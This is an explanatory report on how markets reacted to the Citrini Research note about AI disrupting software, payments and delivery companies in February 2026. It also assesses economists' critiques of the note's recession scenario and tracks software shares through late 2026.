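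| Type of news | Further move in the direction of the news |
|---|---|
| Dividends and share buybacks | +0.35% |
| Earnings | +0.22% |
| Product launches | −0.18% |
| Changes of leadership | −0.18% |
| Commentary linking the wider economy to a share | −0.34% |

A minus sign means part of the first reaction reversed. The researchers conclude that markets "underreact to numbers and overreact to stories". The note most resembles the last type of news in the table, which had the largest reversal. But 82% of those events were good news, so the result mainly describes optimism that faded. The effects are also far smaller than DoorDash's 6.6% fall, and the measured reversal starts after most of the software ETF's recovery had already happened. One of the companies behind the study, Zanista AI, sells the news service that supplied the articles.

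Stories can also contain useful information. *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), a survey of research on financial narratives, describes several studies in which measures of the stories investors were telling predicted prices or economic trends better than traditional indicators. It also links emotionally charged stories to bubbles and crashes. The fact that the note was fictional is therefore not enough to determine whether investors were wrong to react to it.

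The week's events fit this explanation fairly well. American Express, Capital One and DoorDash fell 3 to 5 percentage points more than the companies or sectors most like them, and Gong found unusually heavy trading in large software shares. But the companies most prominent in the note were also the ones it made the strongest arguments against. Investors persuaded by the argument about card fees would have sold American Express, as would those who had merely seen the name.

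### Funds were already betting against software

A hedge fund that expects a share to fall can short it, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back later at a lower price. In early 2026 many funds owned chipmakers and shorted software companies, so they would profit if AI spending helped the chipmakers and AI products hurt the software companies. JPMorgan described positions as "very stretched between Semis and Software" in a client note quoted by the website Circlo.

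The best figures come from Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage, which lends shares and money to hedge funds:

| When | What Goldman's clients were doing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Net exposure to software fell to a record low of 4.2%, from 7% at the start of the year and a past peak of 17.7% | Goyder |
| Early February | Short selling of individual US stocks reached a record in dollar terms, at about twice the value of share purchases | Hedgeweek |
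| 24 February | Short positions in software and IT services were the largest since records began in 2016, and long positions were the smallest | Mackenzie |

Net exposure is the value of the shares funds own minus the value of those they have shorted. The February figures come from Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds ramp up short bets on US equities* and Mackenzie's (2026) *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note*.

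These bets could have softened Monday's fall rather than worsened it. A short position pushes the price down when the fund opens it, but the fund has to buy to close it. A fund that had shorted software before the note came out was making money on Monday, and if it took its profit, its buying would have helped to support the price.

Funds may also have opened more short positions on Monday, which could have deepened the fall. Record short positions on Tuesday are consistent with this, but Mackenzie gives no figure for the previous Friday, and the data cover only Goldman's clients. Few investors wanted to buy. In early February, Goldman's traders had told clients that "no one is stepping in to defend" software shares, according to Goyder. Buyers who thought the selling was foolish still risked losing money if it continued. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) cites a long line of research showing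 that mistaken prices can persist for this reason.

Short positions explain the rebound better. A fund that shorted $100 of the software ETF at Friday's close was $4.70 ahead on Monday evening, but the ETF then rose, and by Thursday evening the fund had lost $2.32. Funds that bought back shares to avoid such losses pushed the price up further, which may partly explain why the ETF recovered so quickly. Goldman told clients on Wednesday that the rebound could continue.

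Funds can also make a fall worse if many of them own the same share and try to sell it at the same time. Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Short Enterprise Software Stocks Amid AI SaaS-pocalypse* (2026) lists Mastercard among the three large American companies that hedge funds most commonly held in February, alongside the chip-equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials. Mastercard seems to have fallen less than American Express, even though the note singles it out, which made it an obvious candidate for this kind of selling.

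Funds were still betting against software three months later. *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May that hedge funds had cut software to its smallest share of their long portfolios since 2019, while continuing to buy chip companies. They were also using more borrowed money than usual, which frightened investors rarely do. This suggests that most funds were acting on a considered view of software that they held before and after the note.

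### AI shares as insurance

The note might have given investors a reason to buy AI shares as well as to sell others. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. The "singularity" in the model is a sudden improvement in AI that makes the economy richer and the typical household poorer. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

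Most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose private shares ordinary people can't buy. Listed AI shares are the closest substitute. With Chen's settings, their dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level just as the household becomes poorer, so the shares work as partial insurance.

People value money more when they have less of it. The model captures this by multiplying the value of each dollar received after the singularity by:

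(new consumption / old consumption)^−γ = 0.75^−4 ≈ 3.2

Here γ measures how much the household dislikes risk, and Chen sets it at 4. With the same weight applied to the $100 share, raising the chance of disaster from 2% to 10% lowers the share's value by about 10% instead of 4%, if interest rates stay the same.

Chen calculates the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend:

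| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

These figures leave out the risk that AI causes human extinction. If one singularity in five caused extinction, the ratio in the bottom row would drop from 2.0 to 1.7, because insurance has no value to people who don't survive.

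The model helps explain why AI shares might be expensive compared with others, but it can't explain Monday's losses, because other shares also become more valuable in the model as the danger grows. Their dividends rise by 20% after a singularity, and households facing a possible loss want to save more. The model's formula implies that a greater danger lowers the value of other shares only if the singularity would cut their dividends by more than about two-thirds. The note predicts a fall that large for DoorDash, but Chen's model has no such company. Chen also chose the model's settings for illustration rather than estimating them from share prices. Chipmakers fell on Monday as well, so there was little sign that investors were rushing to buy AI shares as insurance.

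### How investors have priced other AI news

Borri and colleagues also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Each week, they used the previous 13 weeks of data to re-estimate every US share's exposure to growth in AI use. They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the groups' returns the following week.

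The group most positively exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by an average of 0.60% a week. Without the weeks in which leading AI companies released new models, the gap was 0.34%, so investors had been favouring some companies over others even when there was no major release. Borri and colleagues consider whether the higher returns were a reward for bearing risk or came from investors gradually working out which companies AI would help.

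The second possibility makes the reaction to the note look less strange, because investors would already have been revising their views of AI's winners and losers. But the share returns cover only 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, when AI was spreading unusually fast. OpenRouter's users are also more technical than most AI users.

Investors also seem to distinguish between kinds of bad news about AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of newspaper coverage, found clear differences in how four kinds of AI risk were related to share returns. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, offers a more concrete comparison. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, studied share prices around the release of two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026:

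| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The indexes fell by almost the same amount, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3's price was much closer to those of the other leading models. It threatened companies that sold little besides similar models, such as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

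On 23 February, too, the losses among card and delivery companies matched a particular argument, and a general fright about AI is unlikely to explain that pattern. The DeepSeek episode also shows that public information can take time to affect prices. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, but shares moved mainly from 24 to 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had spread. The Citrini note had likewise been public for a day when the US market opened flat.

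Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused all of these falls. The figures are price changes not adjusted for other news, and both periods were during an earnings season. The second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. A bigger difference from the note is that DeepSeek and Kimi K3 were real products that people could test.

### Was the reaction irrational?

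Michael O'Rourke of Jonestrading thought the reaction was remarkable. He told Vlastelica and Ford that the market had held up through real bad news, but had now fallen sharply over "a literal work of fiction." He had defended the software selling earlier in the month and wasn't dismissing the threat from AI, but he was surprised that investors needed a story to act on it. Thomas George, a portfolio manager at Grizzle Investment Management, found the selling more reasonable. He thought the note raised real concerns even if the worst case never happened, and that it would make shareholders less confident in these stocks.

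George's view is enough to justify a small fall. American Express fell 3.1 percentage points more than the large banks. If the note's scenario would halve the company's value, raising the scenario's probability from 2% to about 8% would account for that difference. Someone who had never considered what AI agents might do to card fees could reasonably have raised their estimate that much.

The speed with which investors changed their minds is harder to defend. The note explained how a crisis could unfold but offered hardly any evidence of how likely one was, and van Geelen gave his own estimate of 10–15% only six days later. Capital One regained most of its loss within two days, although nothing had happened to make the scenario so much less likely. At least part of the selling in the companies the note named was therefore probably an overreaction. The same can't be said confidently of the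 S&P 500, whose fall was small and had several other causes.

### What the authors owned

People asked what Citrini Research stood to gain, because a writer who has shorted a company can profit by frightening its shareholders. According to Fahrutdinov's summary of a Bloomberg interview, the firm had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. Its portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and the Taiwanese chip companies Macronix and MediaTek. Van Geelen said that the portfolio wasn't built for a financial crisis and that critics had called the firm too bullish.

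These holdings make it less likely that Citrini Research was trying to cause a crash, because a crash would probably have reduced the value of the shares it owned. But the denial covers only three of the many companies in the note, and Fahrutdinov doesn't mention anyone outside the firm checking it. The firm also sells subscriptions, so it could benefit from the publicity whatever happened to share prices. Van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the note free if he had known shares would react.

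Much less is documented about Shah. His investment firm, LOTUS, can bet on shares falling, and he also runs a company that makes an AI agent, but the published interviews cited here don't list LOTUS's positions in the companies that the note named. Large US fund managers have to report many of their shareholdings every quarter, but those reports leave out short positions. Asked about the market's reaction, Shah told Bloomberg that he had expected a small one and that it was "definitely larger than we expected", as quoted by Greenberg, in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*

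## Does the note's economic argument hold up?

Share prices can't show whether the note's economics were right. Citrini Research is most convincing about how AI could hurt particular companies and move income from workers to owners. Its argument that this would lead to a long recession is weaker, because investors, central bankers and governments would all have to do too little for more than a year. Citrini is also wrong to claim that the displacement spiral has no natural brake.

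In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, economics writer Smith (2026) separates the note's claims about which industries and jobs AI will disrupt from its claims about what that would do to the whole economy. He mostly takes no position on the first set, though he doubts that coding agents could ruin DoorDash, because anyone could already copy the app and the company's profits come from its head start and its network of users. He objects to the second set because the note contains no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't see which assumptions produce the crash. He can imagine two ways a crash could happen, including a financial crisis caused by failing businesses, but considers neither very likely.

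### Where does the money go?

Many critics attacked Ghost GDP, the note's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is, by definition, a dollar of income to someone, so whoever owns the North Dakota chips in the note's scenario receives the revenue. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also said the note broke basic rules of economic accounting (PYMNTS, *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*) and called it "science fiction" (Deep News, *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*).

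The national accounts also have to balance on the buyers' side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, relies on this identity. If GDP rises, at least one kind of spending must rise too, so measured output can't grow while total demand collapses.

This rules out Ghost GDP as the note defines it, but not a recession, because the identity holds at every level of GDP. Real GDP shrinks in the note's scenario, and productivity can still rise as it does. If people work 6% fewer hours but produce 4% more per hour, output falls by about 2%. But Citrini Research contradicts its own scenario by insisting that "the output is still there" during the recession.

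The argument is stronger when it is about who receives the income. Suppose $10 moves from workers, who spend 90% of their income, to owners, who spend 40%. The workers would have spent $9 and the owners spend $4, so consumption falls by $5 and total saving rises by $5. If a company borrows that $5 to build something, or the government borrows and spends it, total spending stays the same. If nobody does, businesses sell less and cut production, which reduces other people's incomes.

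In the note, workers' share of GDP falls from 56% to 46%. Albrecht puts the US economy at $28 trillion, so about $2.8 trillion a year would move from workers to owners. At the same illustrative spending rates, consumption would fall by $1.4 trillion. Albrecht argues that spending on data centres would absorb the owners' savings. But that spending is $600–800 billion a year in the note, and Citadel Securities already put AI investment at $650 billion in February 2026, so the increase would be at most $150 billion. Part of that would pay for imported chips. Other investment or public spending would have to fill most of the gap.

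The gap might be smaller than this. The note's displaced workers are well paid, and well-paid people usually save more than others, so moving their income to owners would reduce spending less than moving an average worker's income would. The note's estimate that a 2% fall in white-collar employment lowers discretionary spending by 3–4% also looks high. In the note, white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so if a typical 2% of them stopped all their discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5%. A 3–4% drop would require layoffs mainly among the highest earners, or large cutbacks by workers who kept their jobs but feared losing them.

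### Could weak spending shrink the economy?

Some economists take the possibility of a demand shortfall seriously. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the fishing and picking, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items even though its machines could produce 10,000.

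Imas then builds a simple model in which output depends on what people want to buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Baseline spending is spending that doesn't depend on current income. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average amount spent from each extra dollar falls as income moves to owners. The first two columns below show Imas's example, in which prices fall by 30% and baseline spending rises from 38 to 40. The last two use the same formula with the note's labour shares, leaving baseline spending unchanged.

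| | Imas: before AI | Imas: after AI | Note: 2024 | Note: 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 5% | 56% | 46% |
| Spending from an extra dollar | 62 cents | 23.5 cents | 59 cents | 52 cents |
| Output | 100 | 52 | 100 | 85 |

By this formula, the fall in the labour share that the note describes is easily large enough to cause a deep recession. But the formula leaves out investment. In the note's figures, 10 points of income move away from labour, and each dollar moved reduces spending by 70 cents, so investment would have to rise by 7% of GDP to keep output at 100. If it started at 15% of output, as Imas assumes, it would have to reach 22%. That would be a very large increase, but Imas's extreme case would require more than 50%.

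By the note's own figures, workers' share of GDP fell by 8 points between 1974 and 2024 and the economy still grew, which suggests that spending can adjust. In the note's scenario, however, a larger fall takes only four years.

Extra saving normally pushes interest rates down until somebody wants to borrow the money. Imas describes how this can fail. Interest rates can't fall far below zero, and companies won't build factories for customers who have no money, however cheap the loan. Investment then falls, and the economy settles at a low level of output. The companies building data centres would eventually need customers too, which makes the note's story harder to believe. Imas also mentions a slower decline, modelled by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation lowers wages, so each generation saves less and the country gradually runs down its stock of machines and buildings.

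Imas still thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to fall very far, people would have to stop finding new things to want, and governments would have to not intervene. He expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth, and says many people could be badly hurt even while GDP rises.

### Would companies cut too many jobs?

The displacement spiral depends on companies continuing to lay people off even though their customers' incomes are falling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite the note in *The AI Layoff Trap* and argue that sensible companies would continue because each one keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker but bears only a small part of the resulting drop in spending.

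Take a job that pays $100 and that AI can do for $30. The company saves $70. Suppose the worker recovers 30% of the lost income and used to spend half of any income on the industry's products. The industry then loses:

0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

With ten equal competitors, the company that cut the job loses only $3.50 of sales, so it gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains $35. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, companies in this example automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for their combined profits, or twice as much if there are very many competitors. A monopolist would lose the whole $35 and so wouldn't automate too much.

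Companies that know all this still automate, because each one does better by automating regardless of what its competitors do. In the model, lower wages reduce the problem but don't remove it, and more productive AI makes it worse because every company hopes to take customers from the others. Spending by owners also reduces the problem, but in the example they would have to spend half of their extra profit on the industry's products to replace the lost sales.

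This is the best support for the note's claim that sensible decisions by individual companies can add up to a bad result. But it isn't a model of a recession, because in the basic version companies produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices. Very cheap AI also makes a collective loss less likely. If AI is equally easy to install everywhere, companies' combined profits fall only when they lose more in sales than they save by replacing workers. The note's agent costs $2,400 a year and replaces someone on $180,000. At those prices, combined profits would fall only if the replaced workers had spent almost 99% of their pay on the industry's products and recovered none of their lost income.

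Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe their assumptions understate the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. They acknowledge that job losses large enough to test the model haven't happened, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

### Do falling prices act as a brake?

Albrecht argues that the note leaves out the customers' side of each market. When AI makes a service cheaper, its suppliers lose revenue, but their customers keep the difference and can spend it on something else. The note describes many such savings but counts almost none of them. Lower commissions, for example, leave the buyer and seller of a $500,000 house with at least $7,500 more between them. Shops keep the card fees that Mastercard and the banks lose, and delivery drivers keep more of what customers pay.

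Tyler Cowen goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), arguing that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, would not cause a shortage of demand. He reasons that AI companies can't earn billions unless someone buys what AI produces, so prices must fall until most people can afford a lot of it. Falling prices also make people's savings worth more, which encourages them to spend. Cowen accepts that some people would be unhappy with the result.

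These are good reasons to reject the idea of a spiral with no brake, but falling prices can be a weak brake. The note's former product manager, whose income falls from $180,000 to $45,000, would need prices to fall by 75% to be as well off as before. Falling prices also increase the real burden of debt. If wages and prices fall by 10%, a $400,000 mortgage becomes as hard to repay as one of about $444,000 was before. People also don't always buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People didn't want 40,000 times as much light, although they did spend the savings on other things.

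### How fast could AI replace workers?

Citadel Securities doubted that companies could replace people as fast as the note requires. Job postings for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier, and unemployment was 4.28%. In a national survey, the share of working-age adults who used AI every day at work was "unexpectedly stable". The number of start-ups was growing, and building data centres seemed to be creating construction jobs.

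These figures show that the crisis hadn't begun by February 2026, which the note also says. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the job advertisements as contradicting the note's claim that software jobs are already collapsing. But in the note, those advertisements don't fall sharply until November and December 2026.

The firm's argument about the future is more useful. New technologies have usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. Companies have to reorganize their work to use AI, and regulators may intervene. AI also needs chips, buildings and electricity, so if every company tried to replace its office staff at once, the price of computing power would rise and people would again be cheaper than AI for some tasks.

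The computing limit would slow the replacement of workers, but not soon at the note's prices, because running the agent would have to become 75 times more expensive before it cost as much as the product manager. But $200 a month is probably far too low a price for doing a whole job well, and a higher starting price would make the limit take effect sooner. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* raises another practical difficulty. The scenario assumes that developers make extremely capable AI reliable, and get it to do what people intend, during 2026.

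Survey data give a rough idea of how much more work AI would have to take over to raise unemployment to the note's 10.2%. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that employed Americans aged 18–64 spent 4.1–6.3% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saved 1.4–2.2% of their hours by doing so. For unemployment to rise from 4.3% to 10.2%, about 6% of employed people would have to lose their jobs. AI would therefore have to save roughly three to four times as much time as it did then, even if employers turned all of that time into job cuts and nobody found other work. The required increase could be smaller if falling spending caused further layoffs.

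Meng and Chen also caution against taking too much comfort from steady employment figures. They re-estimated two comparisons between occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the more precise one, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work, and the data were compatible with an employment response of up to 0.39 on the same scale. Employers could therefore already have turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, and the effect would be too small for this comparison to detect, though this isn't evidence that they did.

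A formal model also makes the note's pace of job losses look less strange. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, describe an economy in which AI learns from workers and displaces some of them. With settings based on US data, employment falls by 23%, with half of that drop in the first five years. If that early drop is steady, about 5% of jobs would disappear in the 28 months between the note's publication and the date of its memo. But large job losses don't have to come with a shrinking economy. In the model, productivity triples in the long run, so output more than doubles (3 × 0.77 = 2.3).

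Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, unlimited computing power, hardly any new investment and no help from the government. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In Imas's formula, a ten-point fall in labour's share is enough to reduce output if investment and government don't respond, and labour's share can fall that far without almost every worker being replaced.

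### Would people find other work?

Two centuries of history support economists who expect new jobs. Two days after the note came out, Federal Reserve Governor Cook said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that 60% of today's occupations didn't exist in 1940. Citadel Securities cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people chose to consume much more and work only a little less.

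Citrini Research answers that AI will also do the new jobs. Albrecht replies with comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose AI is 100 times better than a person at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. Every hour AI spends on care is an hour it can't spend coding. To provide the same amount of care, AI would give up ten times as much coding as a person would, so people should do the caring.

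The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but the argument holds only if AI doing one job can't also do the other. If companies could run as many copies as they liked for almost nothing, using AI for care would leave no less of it for coding. The argument therefore depends on the computing limit that Citadel Securities describes. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall.

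New work may also arrive too late for the people who need it. Cook warned that jobs could disappear before new ones appeared, and saw early signs of this in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite David Autor and colleagues, who found that technology had displaced more work over the past four decades while new work hadn't always kept up.

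Lichtenberg describes a historical precedent, the "Engels' pause" in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. This supports the note's picture of workers missing out on the gains from new technology, but it counts against the recession the note describes, because the economy kept growing in both periods.

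### What could the Fed and the government do?

The note's narrator thinks interest-rate cuts would do little, and Cook partly agreed. If AI raises productivity and growth stays strong, higher unemployment may not mean the economy has spare capacity. Lower interest rates would then add to inflation without leading to jobs for people whose skills companies no longer need. Cook thought education and training might help more.

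But Cook was describing a boom, while the note describes a collapse in spending. When businesses can't sell what they produce, rate cuts can help by encouraging people to borrow and spend, with much less risk of inflation. Cook's warning therefore supports the note's scenario of lasting unemployment but not its claim that the Fed couldn't fight the recession. Curran (2026), in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, reports that another Fed governor, Christopher Waller, thought the note overstated the effect on employment.

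The trade-off Cook describes could later turn into the weak spending the note predicts. In Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic policies for AI*, 2026), automation first forces the central bank to choose between inflation and jobs. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed to keep everyone employed. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut far enough. Cook also said that greater inequality could lower this "neutral" rate. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies and lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and make workers cheaper to employ.

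Governments can also spend when companies and households won't. If the government keeps spending while its tax receipts fall, as they do in the note, its larger deficit supports demand. The obstacle to this spending in the scenario is political. Citrini Research concedes that the United States won't default, because it prints the currency it borrows in, and points out that the country ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic.

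Congress could be slow to respond. It passed a large relief law within weeks in March 2020, but didn't pass its main stimulus after the 2008 crisis until February 2009, 14 months after the recession began. The note's scenario depends on a similar delay during a recession in which unemployment passes 10% in an election year. Citadel Securities expected democracies to respond to mass displacement of workers, and that seems more likely than not. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) already examines how job losses and a larger share of income going to owners could affect the federal debt.

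Economists disagree about the best remedy partly because they are trying to solve different problems. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want companies to automate less, and find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive to automate too much. In the example with ten competitors, the tax would be $31.50 per task, the part of the $35 loss that falls on the other nine. A basic income wouldn't change any company's decision in their model, but it would let displaced people keep spending, which matters more in a slump. Imas prefers a public investment fund like Alaska's, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital. The note's two fictional laws, a tax on computing power and a public share of AI income, resemble these proposals.

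### Could software loans cause a financial crisis?

Private credit's software loans could go bad without a recession. Suppose all $500 billion of the loans to SaaS companies that the Bank for International Settlements counted fell to 58 cents on the dollar, as Zendesk's loan does in the note. The loss would be about $210 billion, or roughly 8% of the note's $2.5 trillion private-credit market. Executives at the big lenders in the scenario put software at 7–13% of their assets, so those lenders would lose about 3–5.5% of their assets. Investors would be hurt, but Citrini Research itself says that losses like these "should have been survivable".

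The crisis therefore requires life insurers to hold a large share of the bad loans, and regulators to make them raise capital during a panic, when waiting might do less damage. The note omits the most important figure, which is how much software debt the insurers own. Without it, the chain of losses from Zendesk to people's retirement savings is possible but unproven. The offshore reinsurers would make the losses harder to trace, which could frighten investors even if the losses were modest.

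Lenders could also lose money if AI disappoints. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) lists a growing private-credit crisis among the signs that an AI bubble has peaked, because the lenders have too many loans to both software companies and AI data centres. Storm expects AI's effect on productivity to be disappointing, the opposite of the note's premise. Trouble in private credit is weak evidence for the note's scenario, because it could come from the software loans if AI succeeds or the data-centre loans if it fails.

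### Are good mortgages at risk?

The note is right that a lasting fall in white-collar pay would make it hard for reliable borrowers to repay their loans. But the lender doesn't necessarily lose money when a borrower loses a job. Someone who bought a $1 million house with a 20% deposit owes at most $800,000. If the price falls by 11%, as in the note's San Francisco, the house is still worth $890,000. The owner can sell it, repay the loan and keep most of the remaining $90,000.

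Lenders start to lose money on such loans only when prices fall by more than about 20%. The falls of 8–11% in the note's scenario are well short of that. Many sellers in the same few cities could push prices down further, so the danger is real if unemployment there lasts. But in the same scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. Mortgage rates usually follow, so borrowers who still have jobs could refinance and pay less each month.

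### Which links hold?

| Link in the note | Judgement | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Job cuts at customers reduce software companies' income | Sound | Vendors that charge per seat lose seats |
| Each company keeps automating even when this hurts other companies | Sound in theory | Competitors bear most of the lost sales |
| Consumption falls as income moves to owners | Sound | Owners spend less of each dollar, though falling prices offset part of this |
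| Lower consumption causes a long recession | Needs special assumptions | Investment and government spending leave the gap open for over a year |
| Displaced workers find no comparable work | Needs special assumptions | AI is cheap and plentiful enough to do most new jobs too |
| Software defaults spread through life insurers | Needs special assumptions | Insurers hold many of the bad loans and have to sell |
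| Good mortgages cause a banking crisis | Needs special assumptions | House prices fall by more than about 20% |
| Output never circulates as income | Fails | All output is someone's income |
| The spiral has no natural brake | Fails | Prices, interest rates, computing costs and public spending all work against it |

The crash in the note depends on three of its four special assumptions, and could happen without the fourth, a mortgage crisis. James van Geelen put the chance of the crash at 10–15%. For that to be right, each of the three would need about a 50% chance of coming true once the ones before it had (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%).

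## How have software companies and the note's forecasts fared since?

By December 2026, AI had improved about as fast as Citrini Research assumed, but US unemployment was lower than when the note came out. Software shares rose strongly between April and October, then fell again after ServiceNow's third-quarter results, the same event that changes investors' minds in the note. Most of the damage in the scenario happens in 2027 and 2028, so its most important forecasts can't be checked yet.

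### Software shares recovered, then fell again

The software ETF ended February at about $81.50. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) dates its low to April. On 13 April the ETF stood at about $78.70, slightly above its close on the Monday after the note, although it may have been lower on other days that month. From 13 April to 12 October it rose 41% to $111.31. Over the same period, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 13% and one that tracks the Nasdaq 100 gained 21%.

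The table below also uses prices from FinancialContent's *iShares S&P Software Index Fund (NYSE:IGV) Stock Quote* for June and from 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives* for August. The February and April prices come from percentage changes, and the S&P 500 figures are approximate.

| Date | Software ETF | Change since 27 February | S&P 500 since 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | About $78.70 | −3% | Almost unchanged |
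| 30 June | $90.21 | +11% | +7% |
| 26 August | $101.85 | +25% | +12% |
| 12 October | $111.31 | +36% | +13% |

The ETF rose by more than a third between the week of the note and 12 October. But it had fallen so far in January and February that it was only 5.3% up for the year and still 0.7% below its price a year earlier.

Ehsan thinks the rise was mostly "multiple expansion", meaning investors paid more for each dollar of expected profit. Software profits rarely grow fast enough to justify a 41% gain in six months, but a small increase in expected long-run growth can. At a discount rate of 10%, a share worth $100 when investors expect growth of 5% is worth $141 when they expect just under 6.5%. Investors could have raised their expectations that much because, as Ehsan argues, companies prefer to buy AI inside the applications that already hold their data and permissions, but expectations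 could fall just as quickly.

Chip shares did best in the spring. In late June, *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) quoted the consultancy Capital Economics as calling chips "the only game in town", with returns far above those of other AI shares. South Korea's Kospi index, which is heavily weighted towards two memory-chip makers, had just dropped 10% from a record set the week before. By 21 October, semiconductor shares had fallen for nine sessions in a row, their longest losing run since 2006, according to *周期股总在“最便宜”时见顶* (龙), a Chinese summary of an interview with James van Geelen. Hedge funds that owned chipmakers and shorted software probably did well in the spring and much less well by the autumn.

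The scare trade never quite ended. Intuit fell 12% on 26 August, 24/7 Wall St. reported, when investors who had worried about its tax program, TurboTax, began to worry about its accounting program too. ServiceNow's results were a bigger shock. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the software ETF was down 5% on the morning of 29 October, when the S&P 500 fund was down only 0.5%. *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the ETF lost another 3.3% on 17 November. The ETF would have to fall about 27% from its October value to return to its level at the end of February.

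### ServiceNow's imagined report and the real one

In the note, ServiceNow's results for the third quarter of 2026 convince investors that even the largest software vendors are in danger. The company published the real results on 28 October. Revenue rose 20.5% to $4.11 billion, slightly more than analysts expected, and the next day the shares had their worst fall since ServiceNow went public in 2012.

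| | In the note | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Contract growth | Growth in net new contract value slows from 23% to 14% | Growth in revenue contracted for the next 12 months is 20.5%, with 18.5% forecast for the next quarter |
| Staff | The company cuts 15% of its workforce | Moadel and Phillips mention no job cuts |
| Fall in the shares | 18% | 26.9% |
| Explanation | Customers that cut staff cancel licences, and others demand discounts | The company blames the timing of renewals and the way it accounts for AI projects |

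The growth figures in the first row measure different things. Net new contract value is the yearly value of the contracts a vendor gains, minus the value of those it loses. ServiceNow's real forecast was for current remaining performance obligations (cRPO), the revenue it expects to record from existing contracts over the next 12 months. New business is only a small part of that total, so even a sharp slowdown in it reduces the total's growth very little.

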